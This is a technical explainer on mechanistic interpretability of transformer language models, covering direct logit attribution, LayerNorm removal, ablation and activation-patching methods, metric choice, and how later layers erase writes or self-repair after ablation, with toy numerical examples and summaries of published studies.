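Removing LayerNorm makes DLA exact. Baroni and colleagues measured how well frozen DLA predicts the change in the correct token's logit when an attention head's write is subtracted from the final stream. They recomputed the scale after the subtraction and called the resulting change the direct effect, so their term includes the path that Stolfo and colleagues leave out. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect. In a copy with the same amount of extra training but with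 LayerNorm intact, it was 58%. Without LayerNorm, it was zero because dividing by a constant is linear.

The 49% figure is a reason for caution about ordinary models, but it doesn't carry over directly to neurons because it concerns whole heads, and single logits rather than logit differences. A change of scale multiplies the whole logit, so the error for a single logit depends partly on how far that logit is from zero.

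**Entropy neurons stop working without LayerNorm.** Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium didn't change which three entropy neurons were strongest. In the original model, replacing the activation of any of the three with its average raised the loss, but in the model without LayerNorm it had no effect. This supports the explanation that these neurons work through LayerNorm's scale. The extra training caused some of the weakening, though, because the neurons also mattered much less in the retrained copy that kept LayerNorm. The model without LayerNorm was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

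**Removing LayerNorm doesn't make attribution patching more accurate.** This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of copying activations from one run into another. Many had blamed its errors on LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual effects on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small had to choose between names, and found that the estimates were no better without LayerNorm. This suggests that the errors mostly come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

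Models without LayerNorm are useful for checking an explanation, but their neurons have adapted to its removal, so a score that is exact in such a model may not be correct for the original.

### Are neurons' contributions independent?

It is easy to read too much into frozen scores because adding them up is so convenient. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for editing facts in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. As part of the method's justification, it offers a proof that each neuron's contribution to a logit is strictly additive and independent of the other neurons. The proof splits the logit into one term for each write, as DLA does.

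Its formula leaves out the final normalisation, which both models have. The additive part of the claim still holds if we divide every term by the frozen scale, but the independence part does not. In our example, removing neuron 1 alone lowers A's lead by 0.66. If we remove neuron 2 first, removing neuron 1 lowers it by 2.51, from 0.775 to −1.732. That is nearly four times as much, although neuron 1's activation and output vector are the same in both cases.

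The proof also treats every activation as fixed, but removing a neuron from an earlier layer changes later activations. Yang and colleagues found this themselves in GPT-J when they removed the top 100 "query neurons", which help to activate later neurons, from two middle layers. In three nearby layers, the number of active neurons that supply the answer fell from 28, 16 and 33 to 6, 4 and 7.

We therefore can't predict the effect of removing several neurons by adding up their scores. This doesn't mean that the editing method fails, since the edited models were tested directly.

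For last-layer neurons, we can calculate the correct prediction without rerunning the model. We subtract the neurons' writes from the recorded final stream, normalise the result again and compute the new logits. For earlier neurons, this calculation leaves out the responses of later heads and neurons, so we have to change the activation and run the rest of the model again to include them. Some of these responses also come from normalisation, since removing a write rescales what every later block reads, and this is one cause of self-repair.

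## What does ablating or patching a neuron show?

Researchers measure a neuron's total effect by changing its activation and running the rest of the model again. The meaning of the result depends on the new value they choose. Ablation uses a value that carries no information about the current input, while activation patching uses one from a run on a second input, chosen for how it differs from the first.

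### Ways to ablate a neuron

Four replacements are common, and each answers a different question:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It measures what the neuron's whole write contributes.
- **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over a set of texts. It measures what the neuron contributes by departing from its usual activation.
- **Resample ablation** uses the neuron's activation on another text, picked at random. It measures how much the output depends on the activation matching the current text.
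- **Optimal ablation** uses whichever constant does the least damage on average. It measures how much worse the model does if the neuron can't pass on any information about the input.

Suppose neuron 2 in the three-neuron example has an activation of 0.5 on every input. Its average is also 0.5, so mean ablation has no effect. Zero ablation raises A's lead by 0.458, to 0.775. Both results are correct. The neuron holds A's lead down, but it writes the same vector whatever the input, so it can't explain why the model treats one input differently from another. Zero ablation is the right test for predicting what happens if the neuron is deleted, and mean ablation is the right test for learning what information it passes on.

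The choice can even reverse the sign of the result. Suppose that on a second input, the three activations are 1, 0.5 and −2 instead of 2, 0.5 and −1, and the rest of the model contributes (1,0,0) as before. The final stream is then (0,2,5), and B leads by 0.643 after normalisation. The table shows how A's lead on the first input changes when we replace one activation:

| New activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
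|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.656 | +0.458 | +0.575 |
| Average over the two inputs | −0.153 | 0 | −0.316 |
| Value on the second input | −0.316 | 0 | −0.632 |

Neuron 3 pushes towards B on both inputs, so setting it to zero helps A. But it pushes less hard on the first input than on the second, so replacing its activation with the average or with the second input's value hurts A. The last two rows show only that neuron 3 pushes more towards A, or less towards B, on the first input than on the inputs used for comparison. Someone who saw only those rows could easily conclude, wrongly, that it promotes A.

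Zero ablation compares the model's output with and without the neuron's write to the residual stream, so the sign of the effect comes closest to showing which way the neuron pushes. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the effect also includes how later layers respond, so its sign may differ from that of the neuron's direct logit attribution (DLA).

Zero isn't always a realistic value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) slightly prefers the mean because zero generally has no special meaning. ReLU neurons are an exception, since zero is their inactive state, but a neuron that is always active may never come near zero. The mean can be unrealistic too. If a neuron's activation is 10 on a tenth of texts and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1, which never occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore favours values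 the neuron takes on other inputs.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that an ablation can harm a model in two ways. It deletes information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, resample ablation can make the model treat one text partly as if it were another, or leave it with a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model needs the component.

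Their remedy is to choose the replacement a* that keeps the output as close as possible to the original:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(output with activation a, original output)

Here L is a loss that measures how far apart two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each of which does at least as much damage as a*, so their average does too. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, because a* carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

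Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification (IOI), a common task in interpretability research. The model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with *Mary*. Li and Janson also tried replacing activations with those from a run on the same sentence with different names, which disturbs the model less but requires a suitable second sentence for every input.

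| Ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with the changed-names method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the typical component, spoofing accounted for two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths from zero ablation. This is a strong reason not to use the size of an ablation effect to measure how much information a component carries. However, the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and ablating a single neuron may disturb later layers less.

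Optimal ablation also can't show which way a neuron pushes, only that it matters, because it measures distance from the original output, which is never negative. It also takes a lot of compute. There is no formula for a*, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps per component. This is manageable for a few hundred heads but slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons.

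### Patching between two inputs

Ablating a neuron can affect the output for any reason the model needs that neuron, including reasons unrelated to the behavior under study. Activation patching narrows the question by using two inputs that differ in one respect. To study how a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the following procedure:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
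2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how the logits of *Paris* and *Rome* change.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Patching only tests what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish the two people, but misses any that represent both as politicians or prepare the model to name a country. In our example, patching can't detect neuron 2, because its activation is the same on both inputs.

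Researchers usually call the input that produces the behavior of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behavior. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, write the two measures as follows, although they apply them to attention heads:

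necessity = log P(answer | clean) − log P(answer | clean, with the corrupted activation)

sufficiency = log P(answer | corrupted, with the clean activation) − log P(answer | corrupted)

A positive value in either case means the clean activation favours the answer more than the corrupted one does. It doesn't mean the component pushes towards the answer in absolute terms, as the table above shows. To rule out general damage, Kadir and colleagues also required that ablating a head hurt the target task more than it hurt three control tasks on average.

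The result also depends on where in the text one intervenes. Kadir and colleagues ablated heads at every position but patched them only at the last one. The two measurements can disagree just because the head passes information through an earlier position.

### Why restoring and destroying can select different neurons

In our example, the two directions of patching give nearly the same result. The clean and corrupted inputs differ by 0.959 in A's lead. Copying neuron 1's corrupted activation into the clean run removes 33% of this gap, and copying its clean activation into the corrupted run restores 34%. For neuron 3, the figures are 66% and 67%. The two directions agree closely because last-layer writes add up, apart from the final normalisation.

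Earlier neurons feed into nonlinear functions, and there the directions can disagree completely. Suppose that a later neuron C responds to two earlier neurons, each of which is active only on the clean input:

| When C is active | Corrupting one neuron in the clean run | Restoring one neuron in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both are active (AND) | Breaks the behavior | Has no effect |
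| If either is active (OR) | Has no effect | Restores the behavior |
| In proportion to their sum | Partly breaks it | Partly restores it |

In the AND case, restoring one neuron has no effect because the other is still corrupted. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that an automatic search that restores components one at a time and discards any that make no difference can therefore keep only one of the two neurons, or neither. The OR case matters in practice because models often have backup components, which are one source of self-repair. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes searching in both directions and combining the results. This is sensible, but both searches can still miss two neurons in a more complicated relationship, so patching groups of neurons together is also worthwhile.

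Restoring has another limitation, which particularly affects late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of *Prize*. With random words as the corrupted input, the necessity test finds the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings, but the sufficiency test finds only the neuron.

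The neuron passes the sufficiency test on its own because its activation in the clean run already contains the result of everything upstream. Copying that activation into the corrupted run supplies the result without any contribution from the head. So a neuron that restores a behavior may compute the answer itself, or it may only pass on what earlier components computed.

### Isolating one route

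Ordinary patching lets every later component respond to the changed write, so it doesn't show whether a neuron affects the output directly, through a particular head, or both. Path patching tests one of these routes at a time. The researcher runs the model on the clean input but changes what a single later component reads, subtracting the neuron's clean write from the stream and adding its corrupted write. All other components still read the neuron's clean write, so the change reaches the rest of the model only through the chosen component's response.

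If the chosen component is the unembedding (together with the final normalisation), path patching gives the direct effect of the change. If it is a head, path patching shows how much of the neuron's influence passes through that head. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can separate two cases that look identical in ordinary patching: the neuron acts only through the head, or it acts directly while the head amplifies or partly cancels its effect.

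In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) show what patching a route can reveal beyond ablating it. They trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, with N, B and D given in the prompt. The correct digit is the remainder when ⌊N/B^D⌋ is divided by B, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The trained models got 99.8% of new examples right. A linear probe could recover N/B^D almost perfectly from the stream at the token for D (R² = 0.96), but this does not establish that the models calculated the quotient there and sent it on to the answer.

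Blocking the answer positions from reading the token for D cut accuracy to 32%. This shows that accuracy depends on the route, but not what information the route carries. To find that out, Darade and Thorat left the route open and replaced its values with those from a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the answer changed to the second prompt's answer 99.8% of the time. The route therefore carries the digit position, D, and not the quotient, even though the quotient is present in the residual stream. The experiment used a small model trained for one task, but the same two-step test can be applied to routes in any transformer.

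### The choice of metric

All these methods compare the output before and after a change, and the choice of metric partly decides which neurons appear to matter:

| Metric | What the sign shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, A minus B | Whether A gained on B | Ignores all other tokens |
| Probability of the answer | Whether the answer became more likely | Hardly moves near 0% or 100% |
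| Loss on the correct token | Whether the prediction got worse | Doesn't show which rival gained |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original output | Nothing, since it is never negative | Shows only that the output changed |

A neuron that adds 1 to the logit difference between tokens A and B raises A's probability from 50% to 73% if the two tokens were level, but only from 99% to 99.6% if A was already far ahead. The logit difference changes by the same amount in both cases, which is a good reason to use it when the question is about direction. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is useful for finding neurons that affect tokens the researcher didn't think to check.

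Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of metrics. They used IOI sentences and GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had already identified the heads involved. Two of these, called negative name movers, work against the correct name. Zhang and Nanda copied each head's clean output into a corrupted run and counted the head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the sentences by swapping names, the logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative heads, but probability detected only one. (They gave KL divergence a sign by measuring whether a patch brought the output closer to the clean run's.)

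Probability has trouble with negative components because the correct answer is already unlikely in a corrupted run. If its probability is 1%, a harmful component can lower it by at most one percentage point, whereas the logit difference can fall without limit. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommended the logit difference, usually scaled so that 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

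This ratio becomes unstable when the two runs hardly differ, so it is worth reporting the raw difference as well.

Zhang and Nanda also found that the method of corruption matters. Earlier work often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping in a similar word. On IOI, noise made a head that normally helps appear harmful. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces. Researchers have since come to use the noise method less.

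### Testing projection against both interventions

There would be little need for ablation or patching if projection already predicted their results. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, compared the three methods on attention heads in Pythia 410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose between the words *various* and *successful*. Neither word was correct. The researchers measured how the logit difference between the words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and looked for the heads responsible.

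They first ranked all 384 heads by how much their DLA changed between the two counts. They kept the top half, tested those heads one at a time, and built up sets of up to 12 heads from the best 48. Each set received two scores, for which 1 is perfect:

- **Removal:** how much of the count effect disappears when the heads' writes are set to zero.
- **Recovery:** how closely the effect reappears when the heads' writes take their average values from prompts with the other count. This is the average of patching in both directions.

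| Order of symbols | Count effect | Heads in the set | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | 7 on average | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random sets of heads from the same layers had removal scores of only 0.02 to 0.07. The position of the intervention mattered a lot. These scores come from changing what the heads wrote at the last token, whereas changing the same heads at the symbols removed at most 6% of the effect.

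Projection did well as a predictor. Over 500 sets of heads for each order, the correlation between a set's total change in DLA and the effect of ablating it was between 0.84 and 0.92. For patching it was slightly lower, between 0.76 and 0.88. The table compares ways of choosing the same number of heads, using the sum of the removal and recovery scores averaged over the four orders:

| Basis for choosing heads | Removal plus recovery (maximum 2) |
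|---|---|
| Joint search with both interventions | 1.70 |
| Change in DLA | 1.65 |
| Patching each head separately | 1.59 |
| Length of the write | 0.52 |

Choosing by DLA was almost as good as the full search, while choosing by length was far worse. This supports using projection to narrow the candidates. But the comparison favours DLA somewhat, because the search covered only heads that DLA had ranked in the top half. It could have missed heads that act mainly through later components.

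The two interventions disagreed about which heads to choose. Li and colleagues repeated the search with different weights on the two scores:

| Goal of the search | Average number of heads | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal only | 5 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Both equally | 5.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recovery only | 6.25 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Of the heads in either the removal-only set or the balanced set, only 58% were in both. For the recovery-only set and the balanced set, the overlap was 65%. Zeroing a head can shrink the count effect by disrupting the model generally, even if the head doesn't carry the count. A head can also carry enough of the count to change the answer when patched, even though other heads preserve the effect when it is missing. A head that passes both tests is therefore a better candidate than one that does extremely well on only one.

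To test whether the heads matter outside this artificial task, Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports and asked which of two states more of them supported. They had chosen eight heads using only the symbols, with *yes* and *no* as the answers. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy from 77% to 69%, while zeroing random heads from the same layers lowered it by less than one percentage point. Because both tasks used *yes* and *no* as answers, the heads might help weigh evidence or simply help write those words.

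### Finding where a behavior originates

Neither test in that study shows whether a component produces a signal or only passes it on. Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching to address this by copying weights instead of activations. The method uses two versions of a model, such as Llama 3.2 3B before and after training to follow instructions, and gives both the same input. The researchers copy one neuron's gate weights, linear input weights and output vector from the trained version into the original, and measure whether the residual stream moves towards a direction associated with following the instruction.

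An activation copied from the trained version reflects the effects of training on every earlier component as well as on the neuron itself. Copying the neuron's weights instead transfers only the changes to that neuron, whose inputs still come from the original model. A neuron that merely relays a signal from earlier trained components will therefore have little effect after its weights are copied, because that signal is missing.

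On a task that required the answer to be in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of these heads badly damaged the trained model's performance, but restoring them in the original model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered more of it than restoring the heads did. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supplied the top heads, and found many of the neurons that Weight Patching had picked out. They concluded that early neurons form the signal, middle heads gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into output.

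The early neurons worked as a group. No single neuron accounted for the behavior, but performance collapsed suddenly once enough of them were missing. Testing one early neuron could therefore show almost no effect even if the group is essential. The late neurons' effects were closer to additive.

Weight Patching can reveal only what changed in training. If the original model already had a neuron that helps with the task, copying its nearly identical weights will have no effect. The method also measures success by movement along one direction in the stream, so its results depend on choosing the right direction. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model, so Sun and colleagues used a gradient-based estimate for most of their search.

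### Patches that act through a dormant path

Researchers sometimes patch only the part of the residual stream that lies along one direction, rather than a whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a patch can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Our example can reproduce the problem if we ignore normalisation. Suppose that neuron 2 is inactive on a third input and everything else is as on the first, so the final streams are (2,1,5) and (2,1,0). A leads by 1 in both, and replacing one whole stream with the other doesn't change that lead. Now let us patch only along the direction d = (0,0.6,0.8). The streams' dot products with d are 4.6 and 0.6, so the patch subtracts 4d from the first stream:

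(2,1,5) − 4 × (0,0.6,0.8) = (2,−1.4,1.8)

Patching along d raises A's lead from 1 to 3.4, but this doesn't show that the model uses d to choose between A and B. d combines two unrelated directions. One is the third coordinate, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on A's lead through the unembedding. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of direction disconnected. The other is the second coordinate, which they would call dormant because it affects B's logit but is the same on both inputs. Patching along d turns the difference in the third coordinate into a change in the second, and that changes B's logit.

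They found cases of this in language models, on both IOI and factual recall. Patching along a direction in an MLP layer's activation space is especially risky. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, at least three-quarters of the dimensions in that space have no effect on what the layer writes. A search for the direction with the greatest effect can easily combine one of these ineffective dimensions with a dormant direction.

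Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because part of it is disconnected, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the arithmetic above.

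One check is to patch the whole vector too. If this has much less effect than patching one direction, as in our example, the direction may be acting through a dormant path, although other parts of the vector could also be cancelling its effect. Another check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. If the effect vanishes, the patch depended on a difference that the model doesn't normally use.

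Patching one neuron requires no search for a direction and uses an activation that the neuron actually takes. But it can still produce an unusual residual stream if another neuron normally cancels part of what the patched neuron writes. Changing only one of the two leaves a remainder that rarely reaches later layers in an ordinary run and may strongly affect their outputs.

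## When do later layers erase a write or make up for its loss?

Neurons in different layers can cancel each other out. When the later neuron responds to what the earlier one wrote, DLA and ablation can give different results for the earlier neuron, even if we do both correctly. In erasure, a later component writes the negative of something already in the stream, so the DLA of the original write overstates its effect. In self-repair, when we remove a component, later parts of the model change in a way that makes up for some of the loss, so ablation measures an effect smaller than the direct effect.

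Suppose we move neuron 1 from the three-neuron example to an earlier layer, where it still writes (2,0,0), and ignore normalisation. The table compares a later component that erases this write with one that is a backup and writes only when neuron 1 is missing:

| Contribution to A's lead | Eraser | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, ordinary run | +2 | +2 |
| Later component, ordinary run | −2 | 0 |
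| Later component, neuron 1 removed | 0 | +1.5 |
| Total effect of neuron 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

With the eraser, neuron 1 has no net effect on A's lead, although its DLA is +2. With the backup, neuron 1 contributes the full 2 to A's lead in the ordinary run, but ablating it lowers that lead by only 0.5.

The later component's contribution rises after the removal in both cases, so we can't tell from the rise alone whether the component is an eraser or a backup. We also need its contribution in the ordinary run, where an eraser pushes against A and a backup does nothing.

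The later write must also depend on the earlier one. If a third component drives both, removing neuron 1 leaves the later write of −2 in place, so neuron 1's total effect is the full 2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore speak of erasure only when the two writes are causally linked.

### A head whose output later heads erase

Elhage and colleagues had speculated in 2021 that some components free up room in the stream by clearing directions that later layers don't need. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a component's output b through the model, they compared it with the stream a at each later point:

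projection ratio = (a · b) / (length of b)²

A ratio of 1 means that the stream contains as much of b as the component wrote, and 0 means that none is left. The ratio includes everything along that direction, whatever its source. In our example, neuron 1 writes (2,0,0) and the rest of the model has contributed (1,0,0), so the stream just after the write is (3,0,0) and the ratio is 1.5.

The researchers calculated the ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training data. One attention head in the first layer, L0H2 (layers and heads are numbered from zero), stood out. Its ratio was about 1 from when it wrote until the end of the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote against L0H2's output. The projection ratio of their combined output onto L0H2's had a median of −0.907, so together they typically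 removed about 90% of what L0H2 wrote.

To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads copy from, but left it in the stream for everything else. The ratio after the block was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output.

To measure how this affects DLA, the researchers took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 further samples and calculated L0H2's DLA to the difference between their logits. Its correlation with the DLA of the six heads' whole output was only −0.159, probably because those heads also have unrelated functions. The correlation was −0.702 when they used only the part of the heads' output that depends on L0H2. On average, this part cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

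They also looked for prompts on which L0H2's DLA would mislead. They picked four tokens whose unembedding directions happen to align with the head's output, and wrote a prompt for each on which the model predicts that token:

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | *bottom*, *top* | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | *State*, *University* | 1.89 |
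| Start of a Python class, ending in *def* | double underscore, *get* | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | *Church*, *church* | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a sizable DLA in favour of the right answer on all four prompts, but its DLA hardly changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text instead. The same replacement greatly changed the DLA of the other heads that scored highest on these prompts. Someone studying the first prompt might therefore mistake L0H2's DLA for evidence that the head helps the model work out where the object is.

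This test shows that L0H2's write isn't a response to the prompt. A constant write can still raise *bottom* on every text, so the evidence that the DLA overstates the head's effect comes from the six erasing heads instead. Their scores are misleading too, because these heads appear to oppose *bottom* when they are mostly removing L0H2's output. Janiak and colleagues note that they studied one head in one model, and recommend using varied prompts and combining DLA with activation patching.

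### Erasure between neighbouring layers

Larger models also seem to undo much of what they write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the vectors that different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers typically wrote in partly opposite directions, with a cosine between −0.3 and −0.15. Layers further apart mostly wrote at right angles to each other or in broadly the same direction. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

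A cosine of −0.2 is far from chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it means only partial cancellation. If two layers write vectors of equal length with this cosine, the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer was responding to the previous one by scaling the previous layer's contribution from zero to double. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the contribution. When they removed the contribution, the cosine became positive in some layers, mostly early ones, which means the next layer was writing some of what was missing. The same response can therefore look like erasure when the write is present and like self-repair when it is absent.

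MLP layers accounted for most of the opposition, writing against both the attention block just before them and the previous MLP layer. Attention blocks tended to write in similar directions to one another. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze identified from weights could plausibly produce the MLP layers' opposing writes.

The cancellation was also selective. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the next layer to examine the directions where the previous layer had written most. The next layer almost fully reversed the writes in some of these directions and increased those in a smaller group by about half. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several possible features and that the next layer, which has access to more context, removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly.

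Dam and Gopalakrishnan are more cautious. They conclude that cancellation is weak evidence that the model has rejected a feature, because the next MLP writes against most directions to some degree. They divide the next layer's output along the direction of a write into three parts: what its attention heads add, what its MLP would add even without the write, and how much less the MLP adds because the write is there. Only the third part, which they call damping, measures the MLP's response to the write. In all ten gated models they examined, the MLP damped the previous layer's write less than a write that the same layer had made at another token, so damping doesn't single out what the previous layer has just written. This result could still be compatible with the proposal, since a write from another token may suit the context less well.

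DLA is therefore likely to overstate, on average, the push of a neuron in an early or middle layer. We can't correct for this by scaling every estimate down by the same factor, because later layers amplify some directions.

### How much self-repair is there?

McGrath and colleagues named self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They replaced the output of one layer's attention block or MLP with its output on other prompts, and measured how the later layers' direct effects on the model's top token changed:

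compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They held the final normalisation scale fixed throughout. In one example, they ablated the layer 18 attention block, and the layer 20 attention block became much more important, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Many late MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

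The compensatory effect was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where a linear function of the ablated block's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of this self-repair came from MLP layers erasing less, and very little came from attention blocks taking over the ablated block's role.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to general training text. They define self-repair as follows:

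self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In our example, the formula gives 2 for the eraser and 1.5 for the backup, so it counts both as self-repair. A negative value for a head with a positive direct effect means later components contributed less to the logit without the head, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage.

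They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using a million tokens for most of them. Because a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. In every family, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between heads.

The compensation varied even more between tokens. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case removing the head raised the correct token's logit. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the result of ablation. We therefore can't recover a component's direct effect by multiplying its ablation effect by a standard factor.

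### The share due to normalisation

Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention head or MLP layer came after them. The cause was the final normalisation. As with last-layer neurons, removing a write multiplies the logit that remains by the ratio of the old scale S to the new scale S′. The self-repair from this rescaling is

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit + change in direct effect)

Normalisation therefore makes up for some of the loss if the ablation shortens the stream and the remaining logit is positive. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls to 9 × 1.02 = 9.18, a loss of 0.82 instead of 1. If the remaining logit is negative, normalising the shorter stream makes it more negative, which adds to the loss.

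Ablation tends to shorten the stream. For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0% and 100% because extreme values otherwise dominated the average. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share.

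### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to single neurons in the last MLP layer. When they ablated a head just before that layer in Pythia 160M, the neuron that contributed most to the repair usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token in the ordinary run and a less negative one after the ablation. They call this anti-erasure, and it corresponds to the eraser in our example.

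A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In a Llama 7B layer with 11,008 neurons, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt. For the head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These figures come from picking the top neurons separately for each token, which makes a few neurons look more dominant than they are. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly but noticeably, some up and some down, and that many of these changes cancel out. The gains of the top few neurons can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

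### Heads that take over a task

Anti-erasure and normalisation don't explain everything, because some components do take over a missing component's task. The best-known example is the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and earlier research had found eight backup heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how these heads respond:

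| | Ordinary run | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right name over the wrong one | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |

Removing the three main name movers hardly changed the answer. A second experiment checked that the backups were responsible by removing the same heads while holding the backups' outputs at their ordinary values. The lead fell by a further 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other parts of the model presumably made up for some of the difference.

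Gong and colleagues also developed a way to find backups that nobody has identified beforehand. They ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows:

growth = size of effect with main heads removed − size of effect in the intact model

In random pairs of one known backup and one other head, this score ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model, a gradient method that allows for self-repair, did so 67% of the time. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on the intact model can be fully reliable, because a backup that does nothing in that model can look identical to an irrelevant component.

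Normalisation doesn't explain this result. With the normalisation scales held at their original values, the backups kept about 80% of their growth and the method worked better, at 98%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so their response depends on which heads are missing.

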